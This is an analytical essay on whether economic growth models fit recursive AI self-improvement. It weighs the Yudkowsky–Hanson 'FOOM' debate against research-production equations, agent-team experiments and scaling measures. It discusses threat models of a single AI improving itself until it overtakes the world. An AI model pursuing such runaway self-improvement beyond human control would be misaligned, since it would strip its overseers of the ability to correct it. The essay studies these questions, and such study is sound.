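# Do economic models of product improvement capture AI that improves itself?

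## Four ways to get more thinking, and the claim that they scale differently

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems contribute to the research that makes their successors better. Writers on AI have disagreed since the 1960s about whether this process would speed up, keep a steady pace or peter out. Economists are involved because they already have mathematics for something similar in growth models, which relate an economy's output to the labour, machines and ideas that go into it. Much of the argument over whether those models suit AI goes back to a series of late-2008 blog posts by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI might improve itself until it overtook the rest of the world, possibly within weeks. Hanson thought this very unlikely,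 and expected machine intelligence to speed up the economy as a whole.

In *True Sources of Disagreement* (8 December 2008), Yudkowsky traced the dispute to scaling, meaning how much more work gets done with more of something. More thinking can come from adding minds, running the same minds faster, building larger minds or designing better ones. He claimed that each of these follows a different scaling law, so a model of one is a poor guide to the others.

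Ten thousand researchers working for one year, he wrote, cannot do the work of a hundred researchers over a hundred years, although both total ten thousand researcher-years. Much research has to wait for the results of other research. Adding researchers does not shorten that wait, but making them faster does. A hundred researchers who ran as software at a hundred times human speed could do a century of work, with every step in order, in one calendar year. Their instruments would have to keep pace, as Yudkowsky (2008) stipulated for a similar case in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. On brain size, he wrote that a chimpanzee's brain has about a quarter of the volume of a human's, yet four chimpanzees together cannot match one human's thinking. As for design, a chimpanzee by his figure shares 95 per cent of human DNA but understands far less than 95 per cent of what a human can.

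The chimpanzee examples are weaker than the one about researchers. Chimpanzee and human brains differ in both size and wiring, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of each. In a live debate in 2011, Hanson attributed the gap more to the human ability to work in groups than to brain architecture. The examples also show only that four chimpanzees and one human are not interchangeable. Yudkowsky made a stronger claim in a comment of 9 December 2008, where he wrote that the curves for expanding an AI's hardware and redesigning its software are "much sharper" than the curve for speed, let alone the one for numbers.

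In the post of 8 December, Yudkowsky also criticised economists for treating the agents in their models as "little black boxes". By his description, the modeller assumes that these agents resemble humans but are cheaper to build, teach and run, and therefore more numerous. Nobody in the models enlarges an agent's brain or rewrites its software. His main target was Hanson's 1998 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, in which computers are capital that an owner can turn into human-equivalent skilled labour, and the economy ends up doubling every few months. The criticism is fair to that paper, and Yudkowsky (2013) repeated in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that it has no agent smarter than any existing human. The criticism is less fair to Hanson's other writing, since he had discussed whole communities of emulated humans running at high speed.

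In *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, Hanson (2008) answered that a usable model must leave out nearly everything, and that one should ask which omissions mislead most. In reply to Yudkowsky, he added that economists have many detailed models of product improvement, and that larger hardware and redesigned software are parts one could buy and sell. He wrote that how easily such parts improve, and how much improved parts add to a mind's productivity, "is exactly the debate we've been having".

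### Three meanings of "sharper"

Yudkowsky did not define "sharper", and the word can carry at least three meanings. Two terms from economics help to pull them apart. A production function is a rule that gives the output for each combination of inputs, for instance the useful results per year from so many researchers and so many computers. An elasticity is the percentage change in the output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay the same. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, write it as

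ε = ∂ log Y / ∂ log X

where Y is the output and X the input. This is the slope of Y against X on logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. If Y = X^a, the elasticity is a everywhere. With a = 0.5, doubling the input raises the output by about 41 per cent; with a = 2, doubling the input quadruples the output.

On the plainest reading, "sharper" means a steeper slope on logarithmic axes, or a higher elasticity for size or design than for speed or numbers. It could also make the stronger claim that the slope itself rises, so that, for example, the first doubling of brain size raises output by 41 per cent, the second doubles it, and the third quadruples it. The curve Y = X² doesn't meet this stronger condition, because it bends upward on ordinary axes but is a straight line on logarithmic ones. Finally, "sharper" could mean that growth accelerates over time, with each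 year's percentage gain larger than the last.

A steep slope does not imply acceleration. Suppose that computing hardware doubles every two years and that output grows as the cube of hardware. The elasticity is 3, so output grows quickly but at a steady rate, doubling every eight months for as long as hardware keeps its pace. Now suppose that the elasticity is only 0.5, so doubling output takes four times the hardware, but that the output is research on hardware. If we assume, generously, that doubling the research doubles the percentage rate at which hardware grows, growth accelerates despite the shallow slope. A slope that keeps rising also produces acceleration if the input grows at a constant percentage rate, but only until the slope stops rising. Cunningham and colleagues expect that elasticities may well fall as some other input becomes scarce.

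Yudkowsky's own case mixed these meanings. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.*, another post of 9 December, he reduced it to three slogans. One was that humans are so similar to chimpanzees in brain design, and so much more powerful, that the upward slope must be really steep. Another was a question about acceleration: if computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months, what happens when computers do the research? The third was to imagine an AI that suddenly acquires a thousand times as much computing power. This argument does not depend on a sharp curve, since a thousandfold increase in an input with an elasticity of 0.5 still multiplies the output by about 32. Yudkowsky noted that any one of the slogans might be enough for a sudden takeoff. This makes his position sturdier but harder to test, because a measurement showing a shallow slope would not refute the other two arguments.

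### Exponential growth, and growth toward a finite date

Growth models usually track a stock of technology, written A. For Cunningham and colleagues, A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing needed to train a model to a given level of capability. By one simple measure, the computing needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose 700-fold. Ȧ is the amount A gains per unit of time, and Ȧ/A is its growth rate. Ȧ can rise while the growth rate falls. If A starts at 100 and gains 50 in the first year and 60 in the second, its growth rate drops from 50 to 40 per cent.

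In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky explains exponential growth using the example of a friend who earns $100,000 a year and buys a bond that pays $500 a year. The friend has used past earnings to raise his income, but only once, so his cumulative earnings still grow in a straight line. If he instead starts with $100,000 in bonds at 5 per cent and reinvests 80 per cent of the coupons, his holding grows by about 4 per cent every year. This growth follows Ȧ = kA, where A is the size of the holding and k = 0.04, so the holding doubles roughly every seventeen years, however large it gets.

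If the growth rate instead rises in proportion to A, then Ȧ = kA², and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the computers they improve, so every doubling of computing speed also doubles the researchers' speed. Yudkowsky used a similar picture in 2008 for his alternative to Hanson's equations. If the first doubling takes two years, the two kinds of growth compare as follows.

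| Level of A (start = 1) | Years, if every doubling takes two years | Years, if each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 8 | 3.75 |
| 1,024 | 20 | 3.996 |

The right-hand column never exceeds 4. A passes every finite level before the end of the fourth year, and mathematicians call such a point a singularity. Ord, a philosopher who works on risks from AI, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Something missing from the equation must limit A's growth before the singularity, but the equation may still fit well for much of that growth.

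Some growth outruns every exponential without becoming infinite at a finite date. A quantity that starts at 2 and is squared every year grows this way, reaching 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536. Its doubling time halves every year. In the table, the doubling time halves with every *doubling*, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Economists' usual equation, Ȧ = kA^p, cannot describe the squaring case, because p = 1 gives an exponential and any p above 1 gives a singularity.

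Ord thinks the neglected case is the more likely one. AI systems improve in steps, because somebody or something has to design and train each new model. If each round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so no singularity can occur, however quickly the gains grow. This may make little practical difference to capabilities over a few years. But a forecast of infinity by a certain date depends on an assumption about how short the research cycle can get, and continuous-time models leave out the length of that cycle.

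A very fast exponential is also easy to mistake for acceleration. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper illustrated the question of returns with the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, where each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. Some of those neutrons came late, from the slow decay of fission products. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had reached 1.0006 on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, but the growth would still have been exponential. Yudkowsky sorted forecasts for AI by the same number, into a fizzle (below 1), a combustion (slightly above 1) and an explosion (well above 1), though he warned that he did not mean to argue by analogy. Taken literally, such an explosion would have a very short doubling time, but the doubling time need not get any shorter.

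### Good's "unquestionably"

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design still better ones, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

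The problem lies in the last step, because "better" does not specify how much better or how soon. Suppose that each machine designs a superior successor, but the gains are 1, then ½, then ¼, and so on. Every generation improves on its parent, yet the total gain never reaches 2. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, tried to close this gap with a "proportionality thesis", under which an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Even this does not guarantee acceleration. If generations take equal time, intelligence rises linearly when the increases are equal in points on some scale, and exponentially when they are equal in percentage terms.

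Recursive self-improvement is therefore different from self-sustaining acceleration. Acceleration is self-sustaining when the growth rate of AI rises as AI gets better, even with human labour and hardware held constant. In the simplest case, this requires a one per cent increase in A to raise Ȧ by more than one per cent. Ord's definition of recursive self-improvement deliberately includes cases where the gains soon fade. Cunningham and colleagues found the term used so inconsistently that they built their models around acceleration instead. They also reject the idea that fully automating AI research would guarantee acceleration, since ideas may become harder to find and some other input may limit progress.

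Hanson had made much the same distinction in 2008. In the comments under *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he pointed out that growth factors can reinforce one another in a loop without accelerating growth. Yudkowsky agreed that a process applied to itself can even slow down if the returns are poor. But they expected different results. According to a later summary of Yudkowsky's post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, such a process should either flatline or "FOOM", his word for a runaway, and progress on a human scale is the least likely result. Hanson, in *What Core Argument?*, held that dozens of factors usually speed one another up and together produce exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate. The record of the world economy over recent decades favours Hanson. Yudkowsky objected in 2013 that throughout the history of agriculture, science and computing, nobody could use the gains to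 get a larger brain, faster neurons or better neural algorithms.

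## More workers and faster workers

Economists had an equation for Yudkowsky's example of the ten thousand researchers thirteen years before he gave it. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe how research raises an economy's productivity, and modellers now apply it to AI. In the notation of Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, it reads

Ȧ = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

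Ȧ is again the gain in technology per unit of time, R is research effort (for now, the number of researchers) and δ is a constant that sets the pace. The duplication parameter λ is the elasticity of Ȧ with respect to R. Doubling the number of researchers doubles annual progress if λ = 1 and raises it by 41 per cent if λ = 0.5.

The other exponent, β, measures idea difficulty. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δR^λ A^(−β), so with a constant staff, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by a factor of 2^β. If β = 1, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Tadepalli gives examples of easy, one-time gains in AI, such as removing duplicated text from training data. When β is positive, steady growth in A requires steady growth in R, and A then grows λ/β times as fast as R. The ratio λ/β is the return to research, r.

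With a constant staff, the equation has a simple solution:

A_t^β = A_0^β + βδR^λ t

The number of researchers, R, and the years they work, t, affect the result only through the product R^λ t. For ten thousand researchers working for one year, the product is 10,000^λ. For a hundred researchers working for a hundred years, it is 100 × 100^λ. At λ = 1 both equal 10,000, and Yudkowsky's claim fails. At λ = 0.5 they are 100 and 1,000, so the smaller, longer effort counts ten times as much. In general it counts 100^(1−λ) times as much.

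The factor of ten applies to the gain in A^β, so the effect on technology itself depends on β. If A starts at 1 and the short effort raises A^β from 1 to 2, the long effort raises it from 1 to 11. With β = 1, the short effort multiplies technology by 2 and the long effort multiplies it by 11. With β = 2, the factors are 1.41 and 3.3.

When researchers and their instruments all run faster, as in Yudkowsky's example, the speed-up multiplies t and so has an exponent of 1, while headcount has an exponent of λ. At λ = 0.5, matching his hundredfold speed-up by hiring would take ten thousand times as many people.

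The standard model already separates the speed of workers from their number, so this part of Yudkowsky's charge against economists fails. He partly granted the point in 2008, when he remarked in passing that he did not think standard economics has a doubled population halve the doubling time. But a model keeps the two separate only if it raises the number of workers to the power λ and leaves their speed outside the exponent. Recent models of AI research often multiply the stock of computers by the efficiency of the software, call the product labour and raise all of it to the power λ. This treats a system that runs ten times faster as ten ordinary copies, which understates the value of the extra speed if λ is below 1.

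### Why both run into limits

Extra researchers often duplicate one another's work, and they also have to spend time communicating. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained teams of AI agents (language models that carry out tasks on their own) and assumed that each line of communication takes a fixed share c of an agent's time. If all n agents talk to one another, each loses c(n − 1) of its time. With c at 5 per cent, agents in a group of 21 would spend all their time communicating. In a reporting tree the average loss is 2c(n − 1)/n, which at the same c stays below 10 per cent however large the group. In the trained teams, co-ordination took 12 per cent of working time with one specialist and 30 per cent with eight, and the tree fitted this rise much better than the all-to-all network.

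Some steps also have to wait for others. The computer designer Gene Amdahl gave the standard account of this limit in 1967, for computers with several processors. If a share s of a job must run in sequence and the rest divides evenly among N workers, the job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

With s = 0.1, ten workers finish 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred finish 9.2 times as fast, and ten thousand just under ten times as fast. If all the research in Yudkowsky's example were a single job of this kind, the century-long effort would count about 92 times as much as the one-year effort.

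Amdahl's law also implies that λ isn't constant. In the same example, the elasticity of speed with respect to headcount is 0.9 for a lone worker, 0.47 for a team of ten and 0.08 for a team of a hundred. A whole field of research should do better, because extra people can start new projects instead of joining existing ones. Still, a single value of λ is at best an average over a range of team sizes, so it is risky to extrapolate it from hundreds of researchers to millions of AI copies.

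The gains from speed are similarly limited when only the thinking gets faster. If researchers spend three quarters of their time thinking and a quarter waiting for experiments that run at a fixed pace, thinking a hundred times faster raises their output by a factor of only 3.9. Having a hundred times as many researchers, each with their own instruments, would raise output more, by a factor of 10 at λ = 0.5.

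Much AI research is like this, because testing an idea often means training a model. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), which describes research agents built at Meta, notes that an agent that waits for each experiment to finish can test only about 1 to 20 candidate solutions a day on demanding tasks. Eight agents, each with its own graphics processor, ran about eight times as many experiments as one. Extra agents without extra processors would have had little to do, and *AutoScientists* (2026) accordingly recommends using no more experiment agents than the compute available for experiments can keep busy. Ord's minimum length for a round of self-improvement, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, reflects the same constraint, since faster thinking cannot shorten the fixed part of a round.

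### What past research reveals about λ and β

The case for different scaling laws depends on the size of λ, which is hard to measure. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho compared several methods in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). The quickest method divides the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort. From 1948 to 2014, US productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research input by 5.15 per cent, so r is about 0.27. But λ = 1 with β = 3.7 fits that ratio as well as λ = 0.5 with β = 1.85, and the two pairs give results that differ tenfold on Yudkowsky's example.

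Telling them apart requires periods in which effort and technology moved differently, and the American record has few. The two series have a correlation of 0.974, so by the survey's rule of thumb, 67 years of data amount to about three independent observations. A fuller statistical fit puts β at 5.42 and λ at 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82 on λ. If λ is one standard error below that estimate, the small, long effort counts nearly ten times as much as the large, short one, but if λ is one standard error above it, the large, short effort counts 200 times as much. The data cannot exclude λ = 0, at which the number of researchers would make no difference.

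The estimate for Stockfish, an open-source chess program, is firmer. Erdil and colleagues measured the program's technology by how much computing it needed to play at a given strength, and its research effort by how many test runs volunteers' computers completed each day. They found λ = 0.39, β = 0.48 and r = 0.83, with standard errors of 0.08, 0.07 and 0.15. With that λ, a hundred researchers working for a hundred years count for more than sixteen times as much as ten thousand working for one year. Simply dividing the growth rates would have given an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value.

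The chess estimate uses a count of tests as its input, so it describes parallel experiments better than parallel people. Contributors may also run more tests when progress looks promising, which would distort the estimate in an unknown direction. The survey had only one measurement of progress for each of four other software fields, and even the narrowest 90 per cent interval for λ ran from 0.2 to 5.8. Sequeira and Neves (2020) reviewed a wider set of published estimates and found fairly strong diminishing returns to research effort, which supports a λ below 1 but does not determine its value.

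### Teams of AI agents

AI agents offer better evidence about λ, because an experimenter can choose the number of agents and the running time separately. According to the equation, if two teams start from the same place and reach the same level, R^λ t must be equal for both, whatever scale the scores use. Then λ = log(t₁/t₂) / log(R₂/R₁), where R₁ and R₂ are the teams' headcounts and t₁ and t₂ are their times.

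Three experiments from 2026 allow this calculation. Zarov and colleagues compared a team of one lead agent and up to eight specialists with a single agent that had to produce as much text as the whole team. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues had between 1 and 1,024 agents rebuild large programs from scratch in six hours, and scored the results by the share of tests passed. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran one to eight agents for 72 hours on 30 machine-learning competitions and ranked the results against those of human entrants. None of the papers reports λ, so the last column gives values calculated from their results with the formula.

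| Experiment | Change in number of agents | Time to a similar score | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zarov and colleagues, 12 benchmarks | 1 to 9 | one third | about 0.5 |
| Zhan and colleagues, one program | 8 to 128 | one third | about 0.4 |
| Hambardzumyan and colleagues | 1 to 4 | one eighth | about 1.5 |
| Hambardzumyan and colleagues | 4 to 8 | about the same | about 0 |

These values are rough. The second is based on half-hourly checkpoints for a single program, and the last two are based on average ranks with standard errors of three to four percentile points. The tasks also have known targets, whereas the law describes open-ended progress.

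In the first experiment, the estimate of λ depends on whether one counts text or agents. The team and the lone agent produced the same amount of text and scored about equally well, so a unit of parallel work was worth as much as a unit of serial work. If one counts agents, λ is only about 0.5 (more if the lead hired fewer than eight specialists), because the agents spent much of their time waiting for one another. A laboratory pays its human researchers while they wait, but an idle copy of an AI costs little. On all but one benchmark, between 26 and 50 per cent of the team's text lay on the longest chain of dependent steps. For those benchmarks, Amdahl's law with nine agents implies that roughly 17 to 44 per cent of the work was sequential, so even an unlimited number of agents could have worked at most about two to six times as fast as one.

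The amount of code the same teams wrote grew in proportion to N^0.41, where N is the number of specialists. The exponent was 0.66 on open-ended tasks and 0.31 on tasks with a fixed specification, which is consistent with extra workers helping most when they can start something new. But lines of code are a poor measure of useful output. N also leaves out the lead agent, and Zarov and colleagues calculate that this alone could lower the measured exponent to 0.73 even if output grew in exact proportion to team size.

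The competition results fit Yudkowsky's example least well. Eight agents working for three hours reached the 60th percentile on average, while one agent working for 24 hours reached the 57th. At equal processor time the team stayed ahead, and its lead grew to 7.5 points at 144 processor-hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues think that a lone agent gets stuck improving one approach, while a group pursues several. The agents had to share their results to gain this advantage. Eight copies that started afresh each time, without seeing earlier solutions, improved quickly and then levelled off near the single agent's score. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), too, agents that shared findings and had specialised roles beat independent ones, writing graphics-processor code that ran in 1.9 to 27.5 per cent less time.

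Adding agents can also make results worse. In *Avalon-M1*, a single agent scored 48 per cent on a test of command-line work, while the full team scored 42 per cent. When *ResearchGym* (2026) let a research agent launch several training runs at once, the agent spent its time on co-ordination failures and did worse than when it ran them in turn.

Longer serial work also has a mixed record. In *The Sequential Edge* (2025), one model scored 6.6 to 8.9 points higher on science questions when it refined a single answer than when it voted among parallel answers, using the same amount of text. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the reverse for several families of models in mathematics and coding, mainly because later attempts copied earlier ones. On coding tests in *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026), neither method won consistently.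 Among 135 research submissions by nine agents in *Into the Unknown* (2026), longer runs were not associated with better work, although the slower agents may have been the weaker ones. An exponent of 1 on time assumes that the hundredth hour is as productive as the first, apart from the growing difficulty of ideas, which is not always true of current agents.

The closest real case to Yudkowsky's ten thousand researchers comes from mathematics. In 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Around 10,000 agents had worked on it for 88 hours, or about 100 agent-years in total, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. OpenAI gave separate groups different versions of the problem, some calling for a proof and others for a disproof. This kind of search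 is easy to divide. Nearly 100 agents had earlier settled a related question about the Euler equations, which describe flow without viscosity, in about 50 hours. A team of 100 would have needed a year to put as many agent-hours into Navier–Stokes as the larger group did. If λ is 0.5, that team could have matched the larger group's progress in about five weeks, using a tenth of the labour.

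## A larger mind: what more hardware does for a single system

In Yudkowsky's example, four chimpanzees cannot match one human, although together they have about as much brain. Suppose that n brains of size s do an amount of thinking proportional to s^a n^λ. One human then does 4^a times as much thinking as one chimpanzee, and four chimpanzees do 4^λ times as much. The comparison therefore shows that a is greater than λ, but not how large a is. If λ is 0.5, a could be 0.6, and quadrupling the size of a brain would then multiply its output by only 2.3.

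Humans are clearly more than 2.3 times as capable as chimpanzees, so Yudkowsky inferred a steep curve. The inference works only if brain size explains the gap. Another explanation is accumulated culture, which is closely related to the group work that Hanson stressed. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* describes how other animals pass on only their genes, so whatever an individual learns dies with it. Humans also pass on part of what they have learned, so a child with the same brain as its distant ancestors can start from everything people have discovered since.

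In a debate with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo said he had found the analogy with human evolution fairly compelling until he looked at the details. He now thought a sharp cultural shift had caused part of the human leap, and that nothing similar would happen when companies train AI. Yudkowsky replied that AI has its own advantages, since human brains cannot be enlarged or joined together, but one could probably just run more and more of an AI. This is a good reason to expect AI to get more hardware than any brain did, but we cannot infer from it how much a mind gains from having more.

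Something about human brains made it possible to accumulate culture, and a participant in *continuing the takeoffs debate* thought it obvious that simple changes to chimpanzees would make them much better at accumulating it. If so, a small biological change had a very large effect, though an indirect and slow one.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a different objection in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that chimpanzees are nearly useless because evolution never selected them for usefulness. Traits that evolution selects for change gradually, but other traits can change abruptly along the way. People who build AI will aim directly at usefulness, so Christiano expected it to rise more smoothly. In a written exchange with Christiano in 2021, Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. He pointed out that evolution did not select humans for nuclear engineering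 either, yet brains shaped by chipping hand-axes and outwitting rivals turned out to be capable of it. A few genetic changes had made humans capable in many fields at once, so he concluded that changes with such broad effects must exist.

Yudkowsky is right about that last point, and it holds despite Christiano's objection. But we still can't use the comparison to separate the effect of brain size from that of design or culture, and Yudkowsky himself credits a "small design enhancement" in his answer to Christiano, which makes the case less relevant to hardware. AI is a cleaner test, because developers often train several models of different sizes with the same methods and data.

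### The same gain on three scales

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into creating a model. Developers can spend more of it on a larger model, with more adjustable numbers (parameters), or on more training text. Researchers first measured the benefit as prediction error, or loss, which reflects how badly a language model guesses the next piece of text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the formula

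loss = 1.69 + 406/P^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

where P is the number of parameters and D is the amount of text, counted in word fragments. The 1.69 stands for unpredictability in the text that no model can remove. At the budget of their own model, Chinchilla, the best split between size and text gives a loss of about 1.93. Ten times the compute brings this down to about 1.86, an improvement of less than 4 per cent. On this scale, the curve looks almost flat.

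A small fall in loss can still mean a large gain in what a model can do, so later researchers turned to test results. A single test is useful only for a while, since weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100 per cent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many tests into one scale, which became the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They assumed that

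score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(c − d)))

where c is the capability of the model, d is the difficulty of the test and α is how quickly scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. From 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests, a computer finds the values of c, d and α that fit best.

The research institute Epoch AI, which publishes the index, sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, gets 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, gets 150. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it later that month. The best current models are therefore about 24 points above GPT-5, a wider gap than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

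This measure of capability rises in roughly a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points. Ho and colleagues did not build in this pattern, since their fit uses neither compute nor release dates. But the straightness depends on their formula. One more unit of c multiplies the odds of success (the score divided by the shortfall from 100 per cent) by a constant factor, so the index is a kind of logarithm. Plotting the odds themselves would produce a curve.

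The third scale is the time horizon from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

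Time horizons look steep largely because they are an exponential function of capability, which undoes the logarithm. Ho and colleagues found that the horizon in minutes is roughly e^(3.69c − 4.58), where c is capability, so adding a fixed amount of capability multiplies the horizon. When Epoch launched the index, about five points corresponded to one doubling of the horizon, but that rate has not held up well. By this formula, GPT-5 had a horizon of about three hours, and a score 24 points higher would imply over 80 hours. That is three times what METR measured, although the harder tasks may explain some of the difference. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolations from either measure overstate the length of research task that AI can complete inside companies.

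The growth of the horizon over the years also reflects both more compute and better methods. To separate the two, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which uses one training recipe at several sizes, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Horizon rose with training compute at an elasticity of about 0.45, so doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times as much compute. In the terms used for Yudkowsky's "sharper", this is a shallow slope, although the horizon climbs steeply when plotted by year.

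| Measure | Effect of ten times the training compute, same methods |
|---|---|
| Loss | falls by just under 4 per cent |
| ECI | rises by about 9 points |
| Time horizon | rises about 2.8-fold |

The ECI figure comes from converting the slopes that Ho and colleagues measured within three families of Llama models. It is uncertain because the steepest slope is about 1.7 times the shallowest.

None of these measurements shows the slope getting steeper as models grow. The horizon estimates of Whitfill and colleagues span about four orders of magnitude of compute and level off slightly at the top. Part of this may come from the Llama models, which all trained on the same text, so the largest had too little for its size. Correcting for that reduces the bend but does not remove it. With only two model families, the evidence for this bend is weak, but the evidence for an upward bend, which Yudkowsky's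 strongest claim would need, is even weaker.

The horizon also has problems as a measure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous re-analysis, tested the effect of errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

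### Better copies against more copies

Yudkowsky's claim was about how much more work gets done, which loss, ECI and time horizon do not measure. The definition of the ECI gives no way to tell whether a ten-point gain is equivalent to adding two researchers or two thousand. To compare a larger mind with a larger number of minds, we need to know how many of the smaller minds would do as much work as the larger one.

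Cunningham and colleagues supply one. They write the effective amount of AI labour as

C^γ K

where K is the number of AI researchers, which they measure by the computing used to run them. C is capability, defined as e raised to the power of the ECI score. The exponent γ says how much quality is worth in terms of quantity. From a 2023 study of computing trade-offs by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, they take γ to be about 0.15 to 0.3. One more ECI point then has the same effect as 16 to 35 per cent more copies.

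They also estimate that the ECI rises by about 6.5 points when the natural logarithm of training compute rises by 1. They do not use this estimate to compare a larger model with more copies, but it can be used that way. Multiplying training compute by 10 raises its natural logarithm by 2.3, and so raises the ECI by about 15 points. This multiplies C^γ by 10^(6.5γ), which is about 9 if γ is 0.15 and about 89 if γ is 0.3. By comparison, running ten times as many copies of the existing model multiplies effective labour by 10.

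At the low end, enlarging the mind works no better than adding minds, and the break-even value of γ is 1/6.5, or about 0.154. At the high end, effective labour grows almost as the square of training compute, and Yudkowsky would be right that it rises much faster with the size of a mind than with the number of minds.

A larger model also needs more computing for each word it produces, roughly in proportion to its number of parameters. When developers use training compute most efficiently, the number of parameters grows roughly with the square root of that compute, so ten times the compute means about 3.2 times as many parameters. The same chips can then run fewer than a third as many copies, which lowers the gain from 9–89 to about 3–28.

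The slope of 6.5 is probably also too high for this purpose. It comes from a regression across many models, and those with the most compute tend to be newer and to use better methods, so part of the apparent effect of hardware may be due to software. Within the Llama families, where the methods stay fixed, the slope averages 0.168 on the index's original scale, which is about 4 on the ECI. This conversion uses the two models that anchor the index. GPT-5 scored 0.84 above the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the original scale and 20 points above it on the ECI, so one original unit is about 24 points.

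We can check the slope against the time horizon. At five points per doubling of the horizon, a slope of 6.5 implies that ten times the compute lengthens the horizon eightfold, and a slope of 4 implies 3.6-fold. Whitfill and colleagues measured 2.8-fold, which favours the lower slope. However, their evidence overlaps with that of Ho and colleagues, since both include Llama 3.1.

| Gain in effective labour from ten times the training compute | γ = 0.15 | γ = 0.3 |
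|---|---|---|
| ECI slope 6.5 | 9 | 89 |
| ECI slope 6.5, fewer copies on the same chips | 3 | 28 |
| ECI slope 4 | 4 | 16 |
| ECI slope 4, fewer copies on the same chips | 1.3 | 5 |

In the bottom row, a larger mind looks like a poor use of hardware compared with ten times as many copies, but there are two reasons to doubt this. First, Cunningham and colleagues explain that γ comes from dividing one study's result by another's. Multiplying their range by 6.5 gives almost exactly 1 to 2, which suggests the original finding was that ten times the training compute can replace 10 to 100 times the computing at run time. If so, anyone who lowers the slope to 4 should also raise γ to 0.25–0.5, which returns the gain to 10–100. Second, if the 2023 study counted computing rather than copies, its exchange rate already includes the extra computing needed to run a larger model, and subtracting it again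 would count it twice.

Cunningham and colleagues add that the estimate of γ is out of date, and that the two studies behind it used different tasks and generations of models. The 2023 study also predates models that reason at length before answering. Given the available figures, a larger model trained with ten times the compute could therefore be worth anything from barely more than the original to about a hundred copies of it.

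A constant γ may be the wrong assumption. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. A model that cannot write working code does little for a laboratory, even if it is slightly better than its predecessor. Once models can write working code, each further gain matters more. This is the best evidence for a slope that rises with capability. The ECI would not show the rise, because what changes is how much each point adds to research productivity. The slope may also rise over only part of the range, since quality could matter less again once AI does most of the research and something else limits progress.

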